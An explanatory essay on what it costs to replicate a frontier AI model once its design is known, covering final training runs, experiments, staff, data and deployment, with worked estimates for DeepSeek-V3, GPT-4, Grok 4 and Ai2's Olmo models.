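# What it costs to build a frontier AI system when the design is already known

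## What it means for a design to be known, and what remains to be paid for

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable models of its day, together with the machines and software that let people use it. Building one is expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Developers spend part of their budgets on discovery, which means trying out ideas to learn which ones work, and the rest on execution, which means the chips, electricity, data and labour that turn a design into a working product and keep it running.

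What a latecomer has to pay depends on how the leaders' spending divides between exploration and execution. Denain and Wu (2026) argue in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that if most of it goes to exploration, a competitor who learns from the leaders what works could match their results for a fraction of the original cost. If most of it goes to execution, a competitor would still have to pay nearly the full cost, even after learning everything. The split also largely determines how many companies and governments can build such systems and how long a leader stays ahead.

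However, two terms in the argument are ambiguous. "Learning what works" can mean hearing a rumour or downloading a finished model, and "cost" can mean an electricity bill or the price of a data centre. So two people can agree on every fact about a system and still differ a hundredfold on what it would cost to copy.

### How developers make a model

Today's frontier systems are large neural networks. A network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Their values at the end of training are the model's weights. The architecture is the layout of the arithmetic: the number of layers, their width and how they connect.

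A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments about as long as a short word. In pre-training, it predicts each next token in a text trillions of tokens long, and after every batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. The model is then good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant, so the developer post-trains it, typically on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A task with this kind of automatic scoring is called an RL environment.

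All this runs on thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Engineers measure the work in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The amount needed grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at 989 trillion operations a second. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The fraction of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is respectable.

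### Four things a follower might know

The least a follower can know is that a result is possible. Denain and Wu count this among the ways lagging companies learn from leaders, because seeing that something can be done lets them concentrate their efforts on it. This knowledge is nearly free, since anyone who reads the news has it, and it removes the risk of spending years on an unreachable goal. But it isn't enough to make a design known, because the follower still has to find out which of many routes leads to the result, and pay for most of that search.

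The next level of knowledge is the architecture. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3, for example, gave the size and layout of the network, with its 175 billion parameters, and outlined the main sources of its training text. OpenAI did not release the weights, training code or dataset. A team at Meta AI later tried to replicate GPT-3 and produced OPT-175B. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the full development cost of both models, and of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff, including their equity, accounted for between 29% and 49% of the total for each model. So even with a published architecture to copy, Meta still spent a large share of its development costs on research staff, as the developers of the other models did. This evidence is weak, because the estimate relies on guesses about how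 much the listed contributors worked on each project.

A follower with the full recipe is much better off. The recipe is everything beyond the architecture that a builder needs to repeat a training run: settings, data mixture, schedule and code. Few developers publish it, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, does so for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the training text, the code for data processing, training and evaluation, the logs of the runs, snapshots of the models from each stage, and the finished weights. The team says the release is complete, though no release can contain know-how that nobody wrote down.

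The Olmo 3 team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to one of 32 billion. That took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million, or $2 per chip-hour. Olmo 3 is a mid-sized model well short of the frontier, so this figure is no guide to frontier costs. Some of those 56 days went on search, even though the recipe was settled. In the first stage of post-training, the team ran four learning rates side by side. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters, and researchers cannot yet predict from theory the best value for a given base model. A builder who wants exactly Olmo 3 can copy the winning value, but one who changes the model's size or data will probably have to run the comparison again.

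Finally, a follower may have the weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) documents the architecture (61 layers and 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token) and gives the learning rate for each phase of pre-training. It describes the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text only vaguely, as having more mathematics and programming, more languages and less repetition than the previous version's.

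Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who track the openness of AI models, examined what DeepSeek had published. They judged the code insufficient for repeating the training of any DeepSeek model, and the descriptions of data filtering too abstract to reproduce. They suspect that DeepSeek withholds its data because its advantage over competitors lies there. The post-training data are just as obscure. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, the European Open Source AI Index found only a claimed count of 1.5 million examples. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model from its R1 series, a technique called distillation. Anyone repeating the process would need that model or a substitute.

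The weights are therefore most useful to someone who wants to use the system, and of fairly little use to someone who wants to learn how to make the next one. Whoever has them can serve users without doing the training, though that takes a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 fills about 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than one H800 has. Having one of the four kinds of knowledge also doesn't guarantee having the others. Ai2 released the recipe and weights together, while DeepSeek released the weights but withheld an important part of the recipe. The design is known in both cases, as it is for GPT-3, but the follower's position is different in each.

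### Six lines on the bill

Whatever the follower knows, the cost of getting to a deployed system has the same parts:

total = final run + experiments + staff + data + deployment + delay

The final run is the training, from pre-training to post-training, that produces the released model. Experiments are all other development computing, including trial runs, generating synthetic data and training models the developer never releases. Together they make up research compute, and the final runs were the smaller part of it at all three companies that Denain and Wu examined. Staff means the researchers, engineers and managers. Data covers text that a developer collects, licenses or commissions, and the RL environments it builds or buys. Deployment is the cost of serving the model to users, from the data centre to the electricity for each answer.

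Different kinds of knowledge about a design remove different costs. Knowing the architecture shortens the experiments. Having the training recipe removes most of them and, if the data come with it, much of the cost of data as well. Having the weights removes the need for the final training run. In every case, the developer still has to pay for deployment.

Published figures seldom cover more than two or three of the six costs. DeepSeek's much-quoted $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final run. The fullest estimate by Cottier and colleagues includes the final run, experiments and staff, but omits data acquisition and data-centre buildings. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* notes that frontier companies are secretive about their spending, and the outside estimates it cites, several of them above $100 million for a single model, leave out experiments and data. Company accounts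 include all spending but give little breakdown. For Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI could divide operating expenses only into research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, and it could not isolate staff for Anthropic.

Delay is hard to list as a separate cost because the salaries of people who wait and the rent on idle chips may already be counted under other headings. Ettinger and colleagues priced the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model by multiplying the days that elapsed by the size of the cluster and the hourly rate. Their $2.75 million total therefore includes every restart after a crash and at least one day of reinforcement learning lost to unstable machines. A day on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs about $49,000, and adding that amount for delay would count the same day twice. Similarly, Cottier and colleagues count pay from the first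 experiments to publication, so their method already includes the extra salaries when a project slips.

Other methods leave out the cost of idle hardware. Cottier and colleagues count only the chip-hours used to develop a model. This excludes chips that wait between projects, which still lose about 28% of their value in the first year, on the paper's assumption about how fast newer hardware overtakes them. The safe rule is to list under delay only what no other line has recorded. That usually means idle hardware that the compute lines missed, plus sales lost because the model was late. The lost sales can be very large, but they are forgone income and will not appear in a follower's budget.

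### One more run, or starting from nothing

Even when the list of cost items is complete, the amounts depend on what the developer already has. Marginal cost is what a developer pays for one more run on machines it already owns, with people it already employs, while full cost is what a builder pays when starting with nothing. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for training GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy and that the final run cost $40 million. The second figure covers electricity and amortised hardware cost, which is the share of the purchase price assigned to the run based on how long it used the machines. It is a twentieth of the first, yet still more than the strict marginal cost, because it includes part of the price of chips the owner had already bought.

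An invented example shows the range. Suppose a model needs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. The chips cost $40,000 each, including servers and networking, and the building costs $100 million. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Experiments take twice as much computing as the final run. A hundred engineers work for two years at $500,000 a year each, and the data cost $50 million. Renting a chip instead costs $2 an hour, including power and the building. The example excludes deployment and delay.

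| Cost in $ million | Owner, one more run | Newcomer who buys | Newcomer who rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 0 | 400 | in the rent |
| Building | 0 | 100 | in the rent |
| Final run | 3 | 3 | 43 |
| Experiments | 0 | 6 | 86 |
| Staff | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Data | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 3 | 659 | 279 |
| Total with recipe and data in hand | 3 | 553 | 93 |

A newcomer who buys the chips and building pays about 220 times as much as the owner for an identical model. Both figures are correct, within limits. The owner's $3 million holds only if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. If the owner could have rented them out at $2 an hour, the run costs it $43 million in lost rent. The buyer keeps the chips and building after the run and can use them for the next model.

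The last row makes the generous assumptions that the recipe comes with its data, makes the experiments unnecessary and halves the engineers' work. On these assumptions, the recipe saves the renter two-thirds of the bill but the buyer only a sixth, although both have learned the same thing. The value of the knowledge therefore depends on whose costs it reduces. Cottier and colleagues recommend amortised costs for judging the economics of training and deploying models over a long period, and purchase costs for judging the barrier to entry. A builder whom no cloud company will serve faces the buyer's costs however much it knows, and at the present scale those costs are large. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, against $0.9 billion a year to operate it.

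## The final training run

The final training run is the easiest of the six costs for an outsider to estimate. Knowing the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the hourly price of a chip is usually enough to get the right order of magnitude.

### From parameters to dollars

The first step is to count the arithmetic. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The program then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or 4 FLOP. So:

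FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, have a mixture-of-experts architecture. In these models, a small routing calculation picks a few of many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, to process each token. The other experts take up memory but add no arithmetic for that token. The formula also leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text and is usually a small addition in pre-training.

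The next two steps turn arithmetic into chip time and chip time into money:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu price final runs the same way. The chip's data sheet gives its peak speed, but outsiders have to guess the utilisation and the price. For pre-training on H800 chips, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour costs less than a quarter of the same run at 15% and $3.00.

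### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the formula because its developer published both the inputs and the answer. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. An H800 with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour at 25% utilisation. The run therefore needs about 3.7 million chip-hours, which cost $7.4 million at $2 each.

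The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a training cost of $5.576 million, assuming that an H800 GPU rents for $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million GPU hours, an extra stage that taught the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

The formula gave a higher answer because DeepSeek's chip utilisation was above 25%. Dividing the arithmetic by the reported pre-training hours gives 343 trillion FLOP a second for each chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. But DeepSeek did much of the work in FP8, an 8-bit number format that the chip processes faster. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 trillion for FP8 runs, which puts V3's utilisation at 23%. Both percentages describe the same run at the same cost, so a utilisation figure means little without the number format.

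DeepSeek's numbers look plausible, though some people have doubted them, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general scaling formulas to V3 and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, about a tenth below the reported hours. It predicted a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing. Anyone can count the parameters in the released weights, but only DeepSeek knows how much text the model trained on. The arithmetic shows that the reported hours fit the reported model and data, but it can't reveal an earlier failed attempt.

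DeepSeek says the $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. V3 took its two main architectural features from DeepSeek-V2, where the company had already tested them, and the figure does not include the cost of that testing.

The price of $2 an hour is also notional. The report describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s as DeepSeek's own, so the company probably did not rent the chips. At $40,000 per chip, the price used in the earlier invented example, that cluster would cost about $82 million to buy.

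At $2 an hour, the 5,000 GPU hours of post-training cost $10,000, which is little for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. But that figure leaves out the cost of training the R1-series model whose outputs V3 learned from. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, but this similarly excludes the cost of the base model that R1 shares with V3. A builder without that base model would have to pay for it too, which brings the two claimed costs to nearly $6 million in total, excluding research.

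The formula also explains why V3 looked so cheap next to its rivals. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many as V3, and performed comparably or worse. Llama isn't divided into experts, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek therefore saved most of those hours through V3's architecture and didn't need unusually cheap or well-run chips.

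### A run 150 times larger

Frontier developers now train on a much larger scale. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 150 times as much compute as V3's pre-training. At 35% utilisation, a chip with the same peak speed completes about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run would need 401 million chip-hours and cost about $0.8 billion at $2 per chip-hour. On 100,000 chips, it would last 167 days.

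That figure varies from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion across Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and price, so the method can't support an estimate of a frontier run's cost to the nearest million dollars.

Reinforcement learning makes the estimate harder still. The model has to write out its attempts one token at a time before it can learn from them, and chips do this inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it than for pre-training, but give a range of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The FLOP formula also changes. Writing a token takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter, plus another 6 if the developer trains on it, and many attempts teach the model little or nothing.

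If a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP goes to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest runs at 35%, the reinforcement learning costs $562 million and everything else costs $642 million. The total is $1.2 billion, 50% more than if the whole run had achieved 35% utilisation, for the same amount of arithmetic. As developers devote more of their training to reinforcement learning, FLOP counts become a worse guide to cost.

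### Three ways to price a run

Multiplying chip-hours by a rental price is only one way to estimate their cost. Cottier and colleagues compared three methods on frontier models released by the end of 2023.

Their preferred method, amortised hardware cost plus electricity, is the one behind the $40 million for GPT-4. It starts with the price of a chip, multiplies it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiplies again by 1.23 for the network between servers. The yearly 28% loss of value corresponds to chips that improve by a factor of 1.38 a year in performance per dollar. The formula is:

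amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 × ln 10). A new chip and its share of the server and network, together worth $40,000, lose $1.47 of value an hour. Electricity adds 14 cents at the rates in the earlier example, bringing the hourly cost to $1.61. If the chip is a year old when the run starts, it is worth about $29,000 and the hourly cost is $1.21. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then cost an owner about $650 million with new chips or $480 million with year-old ones, compared with $800 million for someone who rents.

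The second method multiplies the chip-hours used by a listed cloud rental price, so it works for models whose hardware costs are hard to determine. But large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates, and on average this method gave estimates about twice as high as the first method's.

Cottier and colleagues used the third method to estimate the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models. They multiplied the computing for the final run by a factor of between 1.2 and 4, to allow for experiments and failed attempts, and then added the cost of research staff. For GPT-4, the amortised cost of hardware over all of development was $90 million, more than twice the cost of the final run alone.

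The difference between methods probably explains why estimates of GPT-4's cost often disagree. Morales, in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, puts its training cost at more than $100 million. That is at least two and a half times the estimate for the final run, but it is consistent with the estimate for full development including staff.

The preferred method leaves out the interest on money borrowed to buy hardware. It is also hard to apply to Google, which trains on its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't sell them. For the TPU v4, "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" uses about $5,200, the geometric mean of a $2,203 estimate based on manufacturing cost and a $12,119 estimate based on the price of comparable GPUs. Its $30 million figure for the final run of Gemini Ultra therefore depends on a chip price that could be wrong by a factor of two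 in either direction.

### How costs grew up to 2023

Across 41 frontier models, the amortised cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs double about every nine months. Estimates based on rental prices gave almost the same growth, 2.5 times a year. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs made more difference, raising the growth rate to about 3 times a year. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

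They also divided the cost of the average run into its parts. AI chips accounted for 44%, the rest of the server for 29%, networking between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. These shares are rough, because the researchers assumed that networking always made up 19% of the hardware cost and based the server's share on price comparisons for just three Nvidia chips. The shares describe a typical cluster of that period and are not evidence that the proportions stayed constant from one model to the next, or that they hold now.

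A follower's costs depend much more on the price of chips than on the price of electricity. Paying double for chips would have raised the cost of an average run by almost half, while free electricity would have cut it by less than a tenth.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent estimate is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training run took 246 million H100 chip-hours and cost $490 million. At 35% utilisation, that would be roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

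Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run in two ways, using rental rates of about $2 an hour and using depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million each time. The two methods had differed by a factor of two for the older models. Their agreement here suggests that the assumed rental price was close to what an owner would pay, but both calculations use the same number of hours, so it doesn't confirm that number. The number of hours comes from what xAI disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how far the company scaled up. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague.

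Electricity was again a small part of the cost. Epoch AI puts consumption at 310 gigawatt-hours and the price at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the bill was between $25 million and $62 million.

Grok 4's cost was well above the older trend. If the cost of the largest run had grown by 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it would have reached about $310 million by July 2025. The record doesn't seem to have risen much since Grok 4. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, plots the most expensive run to date from Epoch AI's database and finds that by July 2026 the cost had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, after inflation. Grok 4 alone accounts for a rise of about that size. The older trend would have given an 18-fold rise by then.

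The apparent levelling off in the cost of the largest runs is more likely due to missing data than to a real plateau, because the database can include only models about which enough is known to make an estimate. Total compute spending is still rising. Epoch AI estimates that it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though much of that money pays for serving users.

For other developers, each figure covers a year of releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final runs of the models it released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5. Epoch AI based that estimate on cloud prices and excluded derisking runs, which prepare for the final one. Denain and Wu's figures imply that MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs for its 2025 models, and that Z.ai spent about $27 million on final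 runs for a year of releases. These totals are uncertain. The estimate for one MiniMax model, the video generator Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for an individual 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI's financial research from May to November 2026 covers data centres, memory prices, revenue and total compute spending, but none of the listed work estimates the cost of a single run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on one run that year, and up to $10 billion within the following two years. The public estimates are well below both figures, but they are weak evidence that he was wrong because they cover none of Anthropic's recent models.

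### What gets cheaper when the design stays the same

The cost of repeating a result falls over time, at a rate that depends on what the follower is trying to repeat. If the design is strictly fixed, with the same architecture, training recipe and data, the number of FLOP is fixed too. The follower can then save only by paying less for each unit of computing or by wasting less of it.

At the rate Cottier and colleagues use, the computing a dollar buys grows 1.38 times a year, so the cost of a given amount of computing halves in a little over two years. They measured this for 32-bit arithmetic, so one-off gains from lower-precision number formats would be additional. Cheaper hardware alone would reduce V3's $5.6 million to about $1.1 million after five years.

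Raising utilisation helps less because it has a ceiling. DeepSeek achieved 35% of the 16-bit peak, so even at 100%, which no real run gets close to, a follower would only cut the cost to about a third.

Most reports of falling AI costs describe reaching the same performance by a different method, rather than repeating the original training run. The best-documented case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, because Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has repeatedly tried to match it as cheaply as possible. Willison (2026) quotes his figures for 2019 and January 2026, Morales reports the 2024 attempt, and *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes the October 2025 attempt.

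| Run | Hardware | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $256 | $43,000 |
| Karpathy's llm.c, 2024 | 8 H100 | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| Karpathy's nanochat, October 2025 | 8 H100 | 12 | $24 | $288 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $24 | $73 |

The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, for reasons that changed over that period. Between 2019 and 2024, the hourly price of the hardware fell ninefold and the training time fell sevenfold. Karpathy wrote a direct implementation of GPT training for the 2024 attempt, so it comes fairly close to repeating a known design on better machines. But he had to use different training text because OpenAI never released its own.

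After 2024, the machine stayed the same and its hourly price fell by only a seventh. The time needed fell eightfold.

Most of that improvement came after October 2025, when the run went from 12 hours to about 3. Each step involved a change to the training recipe. The nanochat leaderboard lists a 24-layer network at 3.04 hours, a 26-layer one trained for relatively less time and partly in FP8 at 2.91, and one trained with a larger batch size at 2.76. All three differ internally from the original GPT-2 and score slightly above it on CORE, a combined measure of 22 tests.

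Hardware that improved by 1.38 times a year would have cut the cost about tenfold in seven years. The remaining factor of 60 or so must come from coarser number formats, better utilisation and changes to the design, but the published figures don't separate them. Applying the 600-fold fall to frontier models would also be risky. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a single eight-chip machine can now train its equivalent. Contributors to nanochat also compete to beat one fixed score, and they can make far more attempts than would be possible with runs on 100,000 chips.

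### Rival rates of algorithmic progress

Researchers call the savings from better methods algorithmic progress. They usually measure it by how quickly the amount of computation (in FLOP) needed to reach a given level of performance falls, which excludes savings from cheaper chips. Published estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of 60, largely because they measure different things.

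The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which examined how accurately models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard samples of text. It found that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Text prediction is a stable measure over a long period, but it misses much of what post-training adds. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a factor of about 6 each year using a broader measure of capability that combines results from many benchmarks.

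The highest rates, 16 to 60 times a year, also date from December 2025 and come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They describe catch-up, which is how quickly the computing needed to match a level of capability falls once some model has reached it.

There are good reasons for catch-up to be faster. A follower can build on what the leaders have published and train on a stronger model's outputs. The FLOP count for the follower's final run excludes the compute used for the stronger model's training and the follower's own experiments. Developers can also optimize a small model for the public benchmarks, so that it matches an older system on those tests but falls short elsewhere.

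The difference between these rates has a large effect on cost. The table applies each rate to the $800 million run above, assuming that hardware also improves by a factor of 1.38 a year.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (design strictly fixed) | $580 million | $420 million |
| 3 times | $190 million | $47 million |
| 6 times | $97 million | $12 million |
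| 16 times | $36 million | $1.6 million |
| 60 times | $10 million | $0.1 million |

The figure in the bottom right-hand corner is hard to believe. It would mean that anyone with $120,000 could match a two-year-old frontier model, and a fall measured over a short period may well not continue for two years.

DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4, and its final run cost $5.6 million against GPT-4's $40 million, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. But DeepSeek claims that V3 performs comparably to GPT-4o, a later and stronger OpenAI model, so the fall for equal performance must have been faster. V3's figure is also based on rental prices, while GPT-4's is amortised. If GPT-4's run would have cost twice as much at rental prices, as was typical, the cost fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. This is a single pair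 of models, and V3 had help from distillation, but the comparison doesn't support a factor of 60 a year.

Comparing a different pair of models gives a very different rate. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and needed an eleventh of the chip-hours. At that rate, the chip-hours needed would fall by a factor of more than 300 in a year. This overstates what was discovered in those five months, because mixture-of-experts designs already existed and Meta had chosen not to use one. Estimates of catch-up can have the same problem whenever they compare an efficient follower with a leader that had other priorities.

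The right rate therefore depends on the builder's goal. A builder who wants a system as capable as Llama 3.1 405B can use a more efficient architecture and save most of the computing. But algorithmic progress doesn't help someone who needs that exact model, perhaps to study it or to check Meta's results. They still have to pay for all the computation that originally took 30.84 million GPU-hours.

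## Experiments and abandoned models

A developer that trains a new model also pays for the computing used to work out its design. In most available records, this computing costs several times as much as the final training runs.

### What developers buy before a final run

Most experiments are comparisons, like the ablations that DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million cost figure. A researcher trains two small models that differ in one component and sees which one predicts unseen text better. To compare data mixtures, the researcher trains two identical models on different mixtures, one with more program code and less web text, for example.

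A change that helps a small model may hurt a larger one, so developers repeat promising tests at several sizes and fit a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's error to the computing used to train it. Before they commit thousands of chips for months, they also do trial runs closer to full size, known as derisking runs.

Companies also use research compute to generate synthetic data, which is text that an existing model writes for the new one to learn from. They also use it to train models that they never release, perhaps because a better one overtook them or because the company held them back for organisational or safety reasons.

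The final-run share is spending on final runs divided by spending on all research compute. It depends on which models a company releases, because runs for abandoned models don't count as final. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research compute, including $100 million on each of two full-scale runs. Its final-run share is 20% if it releases both models and 10% if it releases only one, although the computation is the same.

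### From a small test to the full run

A hypothetical developer planning a final run of 10²⁵ FLOP has to choose between two data mixtures, A and B. It trains a small model on each using 10²⁰ FLOP per model, then repeats the comparison with larger models at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. Each time, it measures the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text.

| Computing | Loss with mixture A | Loss with mixture B |
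|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP, measured | 2.800 | 2.850 |
| 10²¹ FLOP, measured | 2.520 | 2.535 |
| 10²² FLOP, measured | 2.296 | 2.283 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, forecast | 1.859 | 1.791 |

The forecast comes from a common form of scaling law:

loss = E + k × C^(−α)

In this formula, C is the computing in FLOP, E is the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and the developer fits k and α to the measurements. Each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous reduction. Mixture A's loss fell by 0.280 and then by 0.224, which is 0.8 times as much, so the next three tenfold increases should lower it by 0.179, 0.143 and 0.115.

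Mixture A did better in the first two tests and mixture B did better in the third, so a developer who stopped after the second would have picked the wrong mixture. The six tests together use about 0.2% as much computing as the final run.

Real searches cost far more than that, partly because there are many more choices to test. Forecasts across a thousandfold increase in compute are also sensitive to small errors. If noise had raised A's third result by 0.01, A's forecast would have risen by 0.06, nearly the gap between the mixtures. A trial run at 10²⁴ FLOP would leave only a tenfold increase to forecast, but it would cost a tenth as much as the final run and 45 times as much as the six small tests combined.

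Ai2's *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs behind a series of Olmo models with up to 13 billion parameters. The team used these runs to stabilise its training setup, compare starting values for the parameters, and choose settings and data mixtures using scaling laws.

Only 20 of the runs used models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, while 227 used models with 1 billion, 375 with 7 billion, and 156 with 13 billion. Another 35 used a mixture-of-experts model.

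Most of the tests therefore used models as large as the ones Ai2 meant to release, and the team saved money by keeping the tests short. The average test of a 7-billion-parameter model used about half a megawatt-hour of electricity, while fully training Olmo 2 at that size used 157 megawatt-hours. The ratio for the 13-billion-parameter model was also about 1 to 300.

### Ai2's development bill

For that series of models, development used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs used 913, so development took a third of the energy. It took about two-fifths of the chip-hours (680,000 out of 1.65 million). The 913 megawatt-hours include 84 for six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. If these count as experiments, the final runs' share of the energy falls from 67% to 60%.

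*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development took 82.2% of the chip-hours used for Olmo 3, counting all its versions at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs, thousand chip-hours | Development, thousand chip-hours | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
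| Training on sample answers | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| Training on pairs of answers | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

At $2 per chip-hour, the final runs cost $3.0 million and development cost $13.7 million.

Mid-training is a short phase after the main pre-training that uses more carefully chosen text. For Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens, after 6 trillion in pre-training. One such run at 32 billion parameters took about 14,500 chip-hours. Ai2's development work on mid-training and data mixing, which included trying different sources, proportions and orders of text, used enough computing for 166 such runs. The later stages also have small final runs and many candidates to compare.

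Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise in development's share to the extra stages. Pre-training alone involves one major round of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six. The extra stages can't be the whole explanation, because development took 68.5% of the hours even within pre-training, well above its share for the earlier models. Ai2 must also have experimented more during pre-training or kept fuller records.

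The rise was also steeper than the 2026 paper suggests. That paper gives the earlier share as about 50% of total compute, but the 2025 paper says development compute was equal to about 50% of *training* compute, which is about a third of the total.

The table leaves out synthetic data, which Ai2 generated in 4.9 million hours on AMD chips. Those hours aren't directly comparable with hours on the H100s it used for everything else, so energy is the common measure. By the 2026 paper's estimates, generating the data took slightly more electricity than all the final runs combined. With synthetic data included, the final runs account for about 16% of the 12.3 gigawatt-hours the project consumed.

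### Final-run shares at three companies

Commercial developers don't publish records like these, so outsiders have to combine company accounts with their own estimates of the final runs. Denain and Wu did this for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last two disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company and period of spending | Research compute | Final-run share | Research compute per $1 of final runs |
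|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

Olmo 3's final-run share of 17.8% falls within this range, though Ai2 is a non-profit and its models are much smaller than OpenAI's.

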